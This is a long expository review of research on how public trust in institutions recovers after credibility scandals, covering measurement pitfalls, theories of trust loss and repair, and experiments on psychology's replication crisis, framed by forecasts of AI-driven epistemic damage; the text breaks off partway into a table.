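# How trust in institutions recovers after credibility scandals, and what this implies for forecasts about AI

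## What institutional trust is and what would count as recovery

Institutional trust is a person's willingness to rely on an organisation or profession whose work they cannot check. Most people cannot test a vaccine, audit a climate model or question a newspaper's sources, so they depend on the regulators, scientists and reporters who do. A credibility scandal is a public event that gives people reason to doubt an institution's honesty or competence. Researchers in several disciplines have studied trust after such events, using experiments, repeated surveys and records of people's later behaviour.

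Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to cause epistemic damage, meaning harm to a society's ability to find out what is true and to know whom to believe. One route is the liar's dividend, which is the benefit a dishonest person gets from dismissing real evidence as fake once everyone knows that fakes are common. These forecasts rest on an assumption about whether lost trust returns. If it returns within a few years, a run of AI-related scandals would do temporary harm, but otherwise each scandal would add to the damage of the last. Past scandals are the main evidence on whether trust returns, and how to interpret them depends a good deal on what "trust" and "recovery" mean.

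### What people trust, and what for

A common definition of trust, from the management paper *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor it. The paper argues that this willingness depends partly on the truster's general readiness to trust and partly on how the truster judges the other party's competence, integrity and benevolence. Competence (which the paper calls ability) is skill within a particular domain. Integrity is following principles the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is good will towards the truster, apart from any profit motive. These can vary independently, so a well-meaning and honest agency may be poor at statistics, and a highly skilled laboratory may care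 mainly about its sponsors.

Mayer and colleagues designed their model for two people in a workplace and excluded trust in whole social systems. Later researchers applied its three qualities to experts and to science. For example, *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* presents a questionnaire with separate items for expertise, integrity and benevolence. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) added openness to feedback as a fourth quality in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Scientists in that survey scored 3.62 out of 5 overall but 3.33 on openness, according to SWPS University's *How much do we trust scientists?*, so readers who see only the overall score can miss a weakness in one quality.

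Stated trust is what people report in surveys. Reliance is trust shown in behaviour, such as vaccinating a child, citing a paper or paying for a newspaper. Mayer and colleagues distinguished trust from acting on it because the attitude alone carries no risk. In their model, people act only when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Reliance can therefore change while trust stays the same. If a measles outbreak makes refusing vaccination look dangerous, more parents will vaccinate even if their trust in the health agency hasn't changed. People also cooperate without trust when outside controls protect them or when they have no alternative, such as when a school admits only vaccinated children.

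Stated distrust can also exaggerate how much people reject. Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025), in *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the United States*, asked 782 Americans about scientific facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, then showed them the consensus answer and asked whether they accepted it. Acceptance was 95.1% overall and 87.3% among people who said they did not trust science at all. Two of the four studies recruited only people who had said they objected to vaccines. Accepting a fact about electrons has no personal consequences, so these participants might still refuse a doctor's advice. But many people who report no trust in science evidently object to something narrower.

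Trust also varies with its object. General trust is confidence in a whole class of institutions, such as "the media" or "science", rather than in one named body. The *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* from KFF, a US health-policy organisation, shows that a large majority of adults trust their own doctor for health information but only half trust the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Seyd (2025) noted in a review, *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?*, that people trust university scientists more than company scientists, and that in some countries trust in scientists is tied more closely to trust in government than to trust in science. A scandal at one newspaper may therefore leave general trust in the media unchanged while readers move to a rival. It may also cause spillover, a loss of trust in institutions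 or people that had no part in the scandal.

### Fraud, honest error, reversal and cover-up

Fraud is deliberate deception. *Repairing trust in organizations and institutions* (Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem, 2015) cites a British water utility that manipulated its data. The company apologised, paid £10.6 million in compensation to customers and more than £2.5 million in regulatory fines, and replaced its senior managers and board.

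An honest error is a mistake made by people who were trying to get something right. In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published an estimate, by scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, of what climate change will cost the world economy. *Journal Retracts Climate Study After Discovering Errors in Uzbekistan's Economic Data* (The Times of Central Asia, 2025) describes problems that critics found, including serious errors in Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999. The scientists revised their data and method, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the scientists retracted the paper in December 2025. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2025), they and the institute took full responsibility and thanked the critics by name.

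A reversal is a change of official advice or scientific consensus, and it may be an honest response to new evidence. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to withhold peanuts until the age of three. According to *What is causing the rise in food allergy?*, it withdrew that advice in 2008 because supporting data were lacking. A trial published in 2015 then randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat or avoid peanut until the age of five. Among those with no skin reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those assigned to avoid it became allergic, compared with 1.9% of those assigned to eat it. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommended peanut for high-risk infants from as early as four to six months, in most cases after an allergy test.

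A cover-up adds concealment to an earlier failure. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, the UK's National Health Service infected tens of thousands of patients with HIV and hepatitis through contaminated blood and blood products. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) attributes more than 3,000 deaths to the infections and describes how governments refused for decades to hold a public inquiry. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Brian Langstaff, concluded that there had been a cover-up without an organised conspiracy, which he described as "more subtle, more pervasive and more chilling in its implications" (quoted in The Independent).

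These triggers give people different reasons for doubt. Fraud and cover-ups cast doubt on integrity, and a cover-up that harms patients also casts doubt on benevolence. An honest error casts doubt on competence, though a frank retraction may even count in favour of the authors' integrity. A reversal may give the public no good reason to lose trust at all, although in the peanut case a parent could fairly ask why the Academy had given firm advice on such thin evidence. Outsiders often cannot tell these events apart at first, and what looks like an error in the first week may turn out, when documents emerge, to be fraud or the start of a cover-up.

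### Three meanings of recovery

In a hypothetical case, reporters discover that staff at a national Food Testing Office have been certifying samples that nobody tested. The table gives the percentage of adults who say they trust the Office and the average for similar agencies not involved in the scandal.

| | Before the scandal | One year after (lowest point) | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
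| Food Testing Office | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Similar agencies | 70% | 68% | 60% |

If recovery means a return to the old level, trust in the Office is ten points short. This definition is the easiest to apply because it needs only one series of surveys, and most news reports use it.

Recovery can also mean a return to the level that would have held without the scandal. Trust in the similar agencies has drifted down to 60% for reasons unrelated to food testing. If trust in the Office would have drifted the same way, the scandal no longer lowers it, and recovery is complete. If trust in the similar agencies had instead risen to 80%, an Office back at its old 70% would still be ten points below where it would have been without the scandal. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the scandal, so researchers estimate it using comparison institutions, as here, or a natural experiment,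 which uses an event outside the researchers' control to compare exposed people with unexposed people.

Neither of these readings depends on whether the Office now tests its samples. Warranted trust matches how reliable an institution is, so recovery in this sense means that people trust the Office about as much as its work deserves. Suppose the Office changed nothing, the newspapers lost interest, and trust was back at 70% by the eighth year. Survey researchers would record a full recovery, but the trust would be misplaced because families would be eating food that nobody had checked. Trust can also be too low. If the Office brought in outside inspectors who retested every sample and trust still stayed at 40%, people might ignore a recall that could save their lives. The old 70% is not a natural target either, because staff were already skipping tests when trust was at that level.

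Seyd likewise argues that misplaced trust in science is no better than absent trust, and often worse, because it leaves people open to false claims. Bachmann and colleagues also treat distrust of untrustworthy conduct as rational. They cite a case study of Nissan, which decided that the trust between it and its long-standing suppliers had become complacent and deliberately reduced that trust by imposing harder terms.

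Warranted trust matters most for public welfare and is the hardest to measure. Error rates and survey percentages have no common scale, so a laboratory getting 2% of its tests wrong does not mean that 98% of adults should trust it. Researchers can still check whether audits, error rates or replications show an improvement, and whether trust moved in the same direction. Most studies of recovery measure only trust, so they do not show whether the recovery they find was a good thing.

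### The recovery share

To compare scandals of different sizes, it helps to express a recovery as a fraction of the loss:

recovery share = (later level − lowest level) ÷ (level before − lowest level)

For the Food Testing Office this gives (60 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%. The same calculation on the gap between the Office and similar agencies gives 100%, because that gap was zero before the scandal, 28 points when trust in the Office was lowest, and zero again after five years. The first figure measures recovery relative to the Office's own level before the scandal and the second measures it relative to similar agencies, so a study that gives one of them should make clear which it is.

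The measure does not show the size of the loss, so an agency that loses and regains two points scores 100%, as does one that loses and regains thirty. When the loss is small, ordinary sampling error can change the result greatly. The measure is also biased towards finding some recovery. Suppose trust falls from 70% to 50% and stays there, while survey results vary by three points either way. An analyst who compares the lowest reading, 47%, with a later reading of 50% will calculate a recovery of 3 ÷ 23, or 13%, although trust has not risen. Averaging several surveys around the low point reduces this bias.

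Trust may also reach its low point late. Bachmann and colleagues observe that an inquiry can deepen a crisis when it uncovers wrongdoing worse than people had expected. A researcher who stops measuring before the inquiry publishes its findings may mistake a pause in the decline for a recovery.

### How measurement can create or hide a recovery

Survey organisations word their trust questions differently, and so measure different qualities. Pew Research Center (2023) asks Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public", which is mainly a question about benevolence. Ipsos asks whether people trust scientists to tell the truth, which concerns integrity. *Question Wording*, from Stanford University's Political Psychology Research Group, lists a narrower question about how far people trust what scientists say about the environment. A scandal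 over sloppy work might change the answers to one of these questions and barely affect the answers to another. Answers differ even for the same agencies. KFF finds that half the public trusts the CDC for reliable vaccine information, but fewer than half are confident that federal health agencies base their decisions on science. An analyst who took the "before" figure from the first question and the "after" figure from the second would report a loss of trust that had not happened.

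The order of questions also affects the answers. *Science on the mind* reports an experiment in which people who answered questions about science before questions about religion or the paranormal expressed more confidence in the scientific community. A survey organisation could therefore produce a small apparent recovery just by reordering its questionnaire between rounds.

Measured trust also depends on how survey answers are grouped. Seyd reports that about 40% of Americans express a "great deal" of confidence in the scientific community, a similar share "only some", and around 10% "hardly any". If people move from the top answer to the middle one after a scandal, trust falls when only the top answer is counted but stays the same when the two are combined. Seyd also warns that absence of trust is not the same as distrust. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 56% trusted scientists and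 15% distrusted them, so more than a quarter did neither. A move from distrust into this middle group is a partial recovery, but it doesn't change the percentage who trust.

Comparisons between countries need further caution because the same survey answer may not reflect the same attitude everywhere. Yang and Ma (2026), in *The Fragility of Global Comparisons of Perceived Scientist Trustworthiness*, re-scored the survey by Cologna and colleagues to allow for this, and 62 of the 68 countries changed rank. Most shifts were modest, but Uruguay fell 15 places. The integrity questions were hard to adjust in every version of the analysis. This is a problem for studying scandals, because fraud and cover-ups call integrity into question above all. A scandal might also change what people in a country mean when they call an institution honest, though Yang and Ma did not test change over time.

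A falling baseline, like the one in the Food Testing Office example, can hide a recovery. US trust in scientists dipped after the Covid-19 pandemic, but Seyd notes that trust in the military and in religious leaders did too, so some of the dip probably had causes outside science. Comparing an agency with similar ones can also mislead, because a scandal may lower trust in those agencies too, which makes the gap look small and leads the analyst to underestimate the damage.

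An average for the whole public also combines groups whose trust changes at different times. Trust in the CDC dropped sharply among Republicans during the pandemic and later among Democrats, after Donald Trump's re-election and the appointment of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. The average can also rise or hold steady without anyone changing their mind, because the population changes over decades. Some scandals leave a cohort effect, a lasting difference in people who experienced the scandal at a certain age, usually in youth. As those people die and others who never heard of the scandal grow up, average trust rises.

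The choice of start date can by itself determine how much trust appears to have recovered. Pew Research Center's figures for elected officials show this, although no single scandal lies behind them. The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in elected officials was 25% in early 2018, 36% in November 2020, 24% in late 2021 and 25% in autumn 2023. Measured from November 2020, confidence fell 12 points and regained 1 by 2023, a recovery share of 8%. Measured from early 2018, it fell 1 point and regained it, a recovery share of 100%. KFF's series on the CDC has the same problem because it begins at the onset of the pandemic, when trust in the agency's information about the virus was high in both parties. Treating that level as normal sets a standard for recovery that the agency may not have met in an ordinary year.

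## Theories of how trust is lost and regained

Institutions often seem to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, and researchers disagree about why. People may weigh bad news more heavily than good news, interpret all news in light of opinions they already hold, or stop seeing good news once they have turned away from an institution. These explanations imply different speeds of recovery and different advice for institutions trying to regain trust.

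### The asymmetry principle

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant, in which bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. According to the archived record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), the survey listed 45 hypothetical news events and asked respondents whether each one, considered alone, would increase or decrease people's trust in the plant's management, and by how much.

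This design cannot fully separate the size of an event from its direction. If the bad events on a list are bigger than the good ones, they will change trust more even among people who weigh good and bad news equally. Respondents were also predicting their reactions to imaginary news, which people may do poorly.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, raised a different objection. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. But British opinion leaned against such food, so the average result could reflect either a negativity bias, in which bad news is more informative to everyone, or a confirmatory bias, in which opponents picked out the news that suited them. People clearly for or against the technology interpreted events in line with their existing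 beliefs, but bad events still had the greater impact among people with intermediate attitudes.

Two earlier surveys, one about nuclear power and one about the food supply industry, also showed the influence of prior trust. In *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad. Those who distrusted nuclear power also considered bad news more informative than good news. Cvetkovich and colleagues call this the perseverance of trust. It protects an institution that was trusted before a scandal, but it also means that a distrusted institution gets little credit for behaving well.

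More recent experiments suggest that the asymmetry depends on how people get their information. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had 138 Chinese students play two rounds of a game about dividing money. A safe option gave the student and a partner ¥10 each. A risky option gave them either ¥15 each or ¥8 for the student and ¥22 for the partner. Some students believed the partner would choose between these two outcomes, while others believed a random draw would decide. Each student then saw the outcome and rated the options again. When the partner seemed to choose, unfair treatment reduced students' willingness to take the risk more than fair treatment increased it, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). There was no such difference when chance decided. In a separate experiment, 148 students were told about outcomes instead of experiencing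 them, and good and bad information had effects of similar size.

Most people learn about institutional scandals from descriptions. In studies that used descriptions, Zhu and colleagues found no asymmetry, while Slovic found a large one. Their designs differ too much to settle the disagreement. Some early findings in this field have also failed to replicate. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated a study from 2000 in which Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about trust and risk. The replication had 1,070 participants, and its results contradicted the original. It did not test the asymmetry principle, but it shows the danger of relying on a single small sample.

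Bad news probably affects trust more than good news does among people without firm opinions, and perhaps among people who feel personally betrayed. There is much less evidence that this is true of everyone. These studies also measured reactions to single events, whereas recovery after a scandal depends on how people respond to a long series of them.

### Why dishonesty counts for more than error

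People draw different conclusions from a lapse of competence and a lapse of integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains this by people's assumptions about how others behave. People assume that a competent person can perform badly through lack of effort or opportunity, but that an incompetent person cannot perform well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of ability and one failure as weak evidence of incompetence. They also assume that a dishonest person may behave honestly when someone is watching, but that an honest person would not cheat in any situation. An honest act therefore proves little to them, while one dishonest act is strong evidence of bad character. They still see someone who embezzled once as an embezzler after years without another theft.

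An apology confirms guilt, which lowers trust, but it also signals an intention to do better, which raises it. After a lapse of competence, the admission does little damage and people can believe the promise to improve, so by this reasoning an apology should work better than a denial. A denial should work better after a lapse of integrity, because the admission is very damaging and people have little reason to believe the promise.

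Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 business students, who played managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a recorded interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that her former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In one version she had allegedly not known the tax code well enough, and in the other she had allegedly done it deliberately. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. A pilot study with 71 other students had shown that the unproven allegation alone lowered trust.

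The results mostly matched the prediction. Denial worked better after an alleged lapse of integrity, and apology generally worked better after an alleged lapse of competence. The pattern appeared in students' ratings of the applicant's integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

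In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the applicant was guilty. The same pattern held, but students trusted her less when the ruling contradicted what she had said. This loss of trust was smallest when the ruling found her guilty of deliberate wrongdoing. In that case, on most measures, students trusted her almost as much after a false denial as after an honest apology. Neither response appeared to restore trust completely. A later experiment about a company accused of corruption, by Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), has its main finding in its title: *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*.

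An institution should be cautious about taking this as advice. The students had no history with the applicant and nothing to lose, and only she knew what had happened. In a large organisation many people know, and some of them may talk. Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, reject denial for this reason, and also because they define such a failure as one for which the organisation is at least partly responsible.

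An institution's character is also harder to judge than an individual's. If one scientist invents data, people have strong evidence that the scientist is dishonest but weaker evidence that the laboratory is. The evidence against the laboratory becomes much stronger if people learn that its directors knew and kept quiet. A cover-up can do more damage than the original fraud because it implicates the people who run the organisation.

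### How many good years undo one bad one

Slow recovery does not require any bias. A simple calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. Suppose the hypothetical Food Testing Office is either reliable or unreliable, and one citizen is 90% confident that it is reliable. That is odds of 9 to 1. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

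new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if reliable ÷ chance of the evidence if unreliable)

Suppose a reliable office has a 0.5% chance of a fraud scandal in any year and an unreliable one has a 10% chance. A scandal is then 20 times as likely at an unreliable office. A citizen who is 90% confident that an office is reliable puts the odds at 9 to 1. When a scandal breaks, the citizen divides those odds by 20, which gives 0.45 to 1, or 31% confidence.

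A year without fraud is weak evidence that an office is reliable. A reliable office has a 99.5% chance of such a year and an unreliable one has a 90% chance, so each clean year multiplies the odds that the office is reliable by only 1.106. It therefore takes ln 20 ÷ ln 1.106, or about 30, clean years to offset the scandal. The table repeats the calculation for other scandals, treating each as the only kind that can occur. Its last column replaces clean years with independent audits, which a reliable office passes 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50%.

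| Scandal | Yearly chance if reliable | Yearly chance if unreliable | Confidence afterwards | Clean years to return to 90% | Passed audits to return to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 10% | 20% | 82% | 6 | 2 |
| Serious negligence | 2% | 20% | 47% | 12 | 4 |
| Fraud | 0.5% | 10% | 31% | 30 | 5 |

The citizen in this example weighs every piece of evidence correctly. Trust recovers slowly because scandals are rare even at bad institutions, so a year without one is only weak evidence that an institution is good. If good and bad observations were equally strong evidence, one would cancel the other. For example, if a reliable laboratory got 20% of its difficult tests wrong and an unreliable one got 80% wrong, one correct result would restore the trust lost through one mistake.

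The same arithmetic fits Kim and colleagues' account of competence. Suppose that in a given year a competent agency has a 40% chance of tracing a food-poisoning outbreak within days, and an incompetent one has a 2% chance. One such success makes the odds that the agency is competent 20 times higher, far more than enough to outweigh an honest error. An equally convincing act of honesty is hard to think of, because a dishonest agency can usually imitate one.

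People who start with less confidence take longer to reach any given level, although prior confidence doesn't affect how many clean years they need to return to their own starting point. After the fraud, the citizen who began at 90% needs 22 clean years to reach 80% confidence, while someone who began at 50% falls to 5% and needs 44. This can explain why distrustful people in the surveys by Cvetkovich and colleagues still trusted less after good news, but not why they also considered bad news more informative. They seem to start with less confidence and also interpret evidence differently.

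The example assumes that an unreliable office stays unreliable and that wrongdoing comes to light at the same rate as before. Institutions can change both. Suppose the Office replaces its managers and brings in outside inspectors, and the citizen thinks this had a 50% chance of making an unreliable office reliable. The citizen's confidence then jumps from 31% to 66% at once, and a return to 90% takes 16 clean years instead of 30. If instead reporters and inspectors now expose only half as many frauds, a year without a scandal is weaker evidence of reliability, and the original 30 years become 62.

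### The sampling trap

The citizen in this example also sees every clean year, but people who stop relying on an institution often do not. People who overrate something keep using it and may discover their mistake, while those who underrate it stay away and never collect the evidence that would correct them. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

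Suppose a newspaper reader's confidence falls from 90% to 31% after a fraud, as in the table, and the reader cancels a subscription but would resubscribe if confidence recovered to 50%. Eight clean years would be enough to restore it to that level if the reader saw them. But someone who no longer reads the paper misses its accurate reporting and still hears about any new scandal, because rival outlets will cover it. The reader's confidence can stay at 31% or fall further, however much the paper improves.

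*Why So Cynical?* reports an experiment on how distrust between individuals can persist when people learn only about those they trust. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how many were trustworthy, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Those who learned how every stranger would have behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, so at least part of the distrust came from missing information.

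In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory of this trap to people who use an option less, without abandoning it entirely, when they think badly of it. They gather less evidence about it, so their low opinions are corrected more slowly than their high ones. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) extended the argument from one person's estimate to collective valuations. For instance, a restaurant's average rating may stay low if it deters the customers who would have raised it.

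The trap's effect on an institution depends on whether people can leave and what they learn by staying. Readers can easily drop a newspaper, and those who stay can sometimes check its stories against events. People can't choose a different national food regulator, and they learn little by relying on it, because eating inspected food doesn't show them whether anyone tested it. They depend on auditors, journalists and other third parties for evidence, so a reform that none of them reports may do nothing for trust.

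### How organisations can repair trust

Gillespie and Dietz argue that an organisation has two tasks after a serious failure. The first, distrust regulation, is to fix what caused the failure and stop people from repeating it, through rules, monitoring, sanctions and the removal of incentives to misbehave. The second, trustworthiness demonstration, is to give people positive reasons to trust it again, such as apologies, compensation and visibly competent work. Constraints alone are not enough, because preventing an organisation from cheating does not show that it is skilled or that it cares.

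They predict that demonstrations will work better after a failure of ability, and constraints better after a failure of integrity or benevolence. This follows from the argument that people discount a display of honesty but give credit for a display of skill. Their reasoning also fits the Bayesian example, in which new inspectors help by making it more likely that the institution has changed. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) similarly proposes that voluntary apologies, compensation and structural change help when they convince victims that the cause of the violation is unlikely to recur.

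Gillespie and Dietz expect controls to restore more trust when an organisation adopts them voluntarily. If a government imposes them, people may think the organisation is complying only to avoid punishment and will look for ways round the rules. They also expect isolated reforms to achieve little. An ethics course will not convince people if managers still reward staff only for hitting targets, and one contradictory signal can undo several good ones. On this view, trust should barely rise until most parts of the organisation are consistent with one another.

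They divide the repair process into four stages:

1. The organisation promptly acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops any continuing danger.
2. It investigates the causes throughout the organisation, fast enough to forestall rumours but not so fast that it gets them wrong.
3. It reforms whatever the investigation found at fault, and apologises and compensates people where it was responsible.
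4. It evaluates whether the reforms worked and corrects them if they did not.

Gillespie and Dietz expect concealing the findings to be worse than disclosing them, even if disclosure deepens the crisis at first, especially with employees who already know part of the story. However, their framework is about employees, and they built it from theory and case accounts rather than a direct test. The public knows far less about how an organisation works internally, so people outside it may miss both the inconsistencies and the reforms.

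Bachmann and colleagues consider a wider range of people, including customers, investors and citizens, and describe six mechanisms of repair. Sense-making establishes a shared account of what went wrong, but it can fail if an organisation blames a few prominent people without addressing the underlying causes. The relational approach uses apologies, punishment and compensation to restore the balance between offender and victim. But a punishment may be largely symbolic. Fred Goodwin, who led the Royal Bank of Scotland into a £45 billion bailout, lost his knighthood but kept a pension of £342,500 a year. Lawyers often advise organisations not to apologise, because an apology may create legal liability.

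Two more mechanisms change how people inside the organisation behave. Regulation and control uses formal rules, and ethical culture uses shared values and norms. Strict rules can reassure outsiders while demotivating staff, as they did at the engineering company Siemens after its bribery scandal. People may also doubt that rules will last. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of Russian bank depositors in which state ownership of a bank predicted recovered trust over and above state regulation, because depositors considered regulations easier to reverse.

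Transparency gives outsiders more information about what an organisation does, while transference uses their trust in a third party to rebuild trust in the organisation. For example, Bachmann and colleagues describe research on a British parliamentary inquiry into the four largest audit firms after the 2008 financial crisis, in which the perceived impartiality of the inquiry's leaders helped restore the firms' standing. Transference can work quickly, but it can also raise trust without making the organisation more reliable. Transparency carries less of this risk because the information may show that the organisation does not deserve more trust. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism is enough to restore trust.

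### Rival predictions

These theories disagree in ways that surveys, records of behaviour and natural experiments could test:

- If bad news outweighs good news for everyone, trust should fall fast and recover slowly in every group. If prior opinions matter more, people with firm views should barely move, and most of the fall and recovery should occur among the undecided.
- If dishonesty is more telling than error, trust should take longer to return after a fraud than after an honest mistake that did similar harm. If any lapse damages people's view of all an institution's qualities, the type of scandal should make little difference.
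- If people learn from evidence, trust should rise faster after informative events such as independent audits. If they simply forget, it should rise with time even when nothing has changed.
- If the sampling trap is strong, renewed contact with an improved institution should raise trust among people who had left. A fair test needs something other than their own choice to bring them back, because people who return voluntarily may already have regained some trust.
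- If Gillespie and Dietz are right, outside controls should restore more trust after a fraud than after an error, and displays of competence should do more after an error than after a fraud.

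## Experiments on failed replications, corrections and apologies

Experiments can test some of these predictions, because researchers decide who hears about a failure and what those people hear next. Psychologists have run many such experiments about their own field, which went through a credibility scandal in the 2010s.

### The replication crisis

Replicating a study means repeating it to see whether the result holds. *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* describes how doubts about replication spread through psychology. One paper reported nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, an awareness of future events. Many psychologists wondered how a journal could have published it, and blamed the freedom researchers have in designing and analysing their studies. Independent teams then failed to replicate the results. Around the same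 time, the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to fabricating data.

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of more than 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Its paper, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), reported that 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the replications did, and that the effects in the replications were half as large. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong. The second team may miss a real effect or use a method that differs in an important way, as the Association for Psychological Science pointed out in *Report Demonstrates Need for Improved Reproducibility in Psychological Science*. Brian Nosek, who coordinated the project, told reporters it was not "a pessimistic story" but an example of science correcting itself, according to The Psychologist,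 the British Psychological Society's magazine.

Stapel committed fraud, but the failed replications are harder to classify. They could result from honest errors, the ordinary uncertainty of a young science, or researchers trying analyses until one worked, which is closer to dishonesty. The public could reasonably accept any of these explanations, and in some of the experiments below, the experimenters told participants which one to adopt.

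### How much trust a failed replication costs

Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020), in *No replication, no trust?*, recruited 1,451 people for five studies on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do short tasks for pay. In the first study, 271 people read a description of the Open Science Collaboration's project and guessed how many of the 100 studies had replicated. Only eleven had already heard of the project. The average guess was 61, and people who guessed higher tended to trust psychologists more (correlation 0.33). *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (Wingen, 2022) reprints the article in full.

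In the second study, the researchers told each of 269 people that 39, 61 or 83 of the 100 studies had replicated. The lowest number is close to the real result. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the psychological science community averaged 4.63 among those who read 39, 4.94 for 61 and 5.26 for 83. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). With a gap of that size, about 69% of the more trusting group score above the average of the less trusting one. The third study found nearly the same gap (d = 0.48).

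These figures probably overstate how much the real news harmed trust, because they compare bad news with unusually good news. People in the first study had expected about 61 successes. The group told of 39 successes trusted psychologists only 0.31 points less than the group told of 61 (d = 0.22), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The loss of trust may also be limited to past research. *The "replication crisis" in the public eye* (Mede, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) summarises an experiment by Anvari and Lakens in which people who learned about psychology's low replication rate trusted its past research less, while their trust in its future research did not appear to change. Whether that response is sensible depends on whether the discipline has improved.

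Mede and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues (2020) about a single study rather than a whole discipline. The 484 participants learned whether a replication had succeeded or failed, and whether the original laboratory or a different one had done it. After a failure, they rated the study less credible and its authors less trustworthy. The outcome accounted for about 15% of the variation in these ratings, a large effect for an experiment of this kind. Who had done the replication made no meaningful difference, although scientists would give more weight to a success by an independent laboratory, since the original team may repeat its own mistakes.

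### Messages about reform

Wingen and colleagues tried three ways of repairing the damage to trust. In the third study, some of the 297 participants read that only 39 studies had replicated but that psychology had since become much more open, through preregistration (recording hypotheses and methods before collecting data) and the sharing of data and materials. Trust averaged 5.27 among people who read that 83 studies had replicated, 4.66 among those who read only about the 39, and 4.80 among those who also read about the reforms. If 5.27 stands in for trust before the scandal, the recovery share is 0.14 ÷ 0.61, or 23%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from slight further damage to repair of most of the loss.

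The fourth study tested explanations for failed replications. Some participants read that psychologists chase spectacular results, repeat experiments until a surprising effect appears and leave duller findings unpublished. Others read that people are difficult to study because small differences in mood or procedure can change a result. Trust averaged 4.45 after the first explanation and 4.80 after the second (d = 0.31), which fits the theory that people judge dishonesty more harshly than error. However, neither group differed significantly from people who read no explanation (4.76), so the innocent explanation did not restore trust either. People given no explanation may have already assumed an innocent cause.

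In the fifth study, participants read that questionable research practices had caused the low replication rate and that psychologists had since reformed. They also read made-up results from a new project in 2018, which had replicated 83 of 100 recent studies in one version and only 41 in the other. Trust averaged 4.54 in the first group and 4.32 in the second, which was not a significant difference (d = 0.19). In the second study, by contrast, a replication rate of 83 rather than 39 had raised trust by more than 0.6 points. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that a good record raises trust less when it follows a bad one. Someone weighing evidence as in the Food Testing Office example should have found 83 successes in 100 very informative. Participants may have doubted a single new project, or they may have kept thinking about the questionable practices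 they had just read about.

Methner, Dahme and Menzel (2023), in *The "Replication Crisis" and Trust in Psychological Science*, suspected that the texts in these studies were too short (the longest had 307 words). They made an animated video of about seven and a half minutes that explained how psychologists do research, what the replication crisis was and what might have caused it. A longer version, of about eleven minutes, also showed how preregistration, open data and other reforms address each cause, and how psychologists had built these reforms into professional societies, funding policies, job advertisements and teaching. They showed one of the two videos to each of 390 people in Germany, most of whom had never heard of the crisis.

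People who saw the longer video trusted psychologists more (5.2 versus 5.0 out of 7, d = 0.26) and also trusted current findings more (d = 0.21). They trusted findings from before the crisis less (3.7 versus 4.4), a bigger change than either gain. Methner and colleagues take this as a sign that participants responded to the information, because a film that was merely cheerful should have raised trust in old and new findings alike. The pattern is also close to warranted trust, if the reforms work.

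| Message | Comparison group | People in each group | Effect on trust (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short text on transparency (Wingen and colleagues) | Read about 39 replications only | 96 and 100 | 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.39 |
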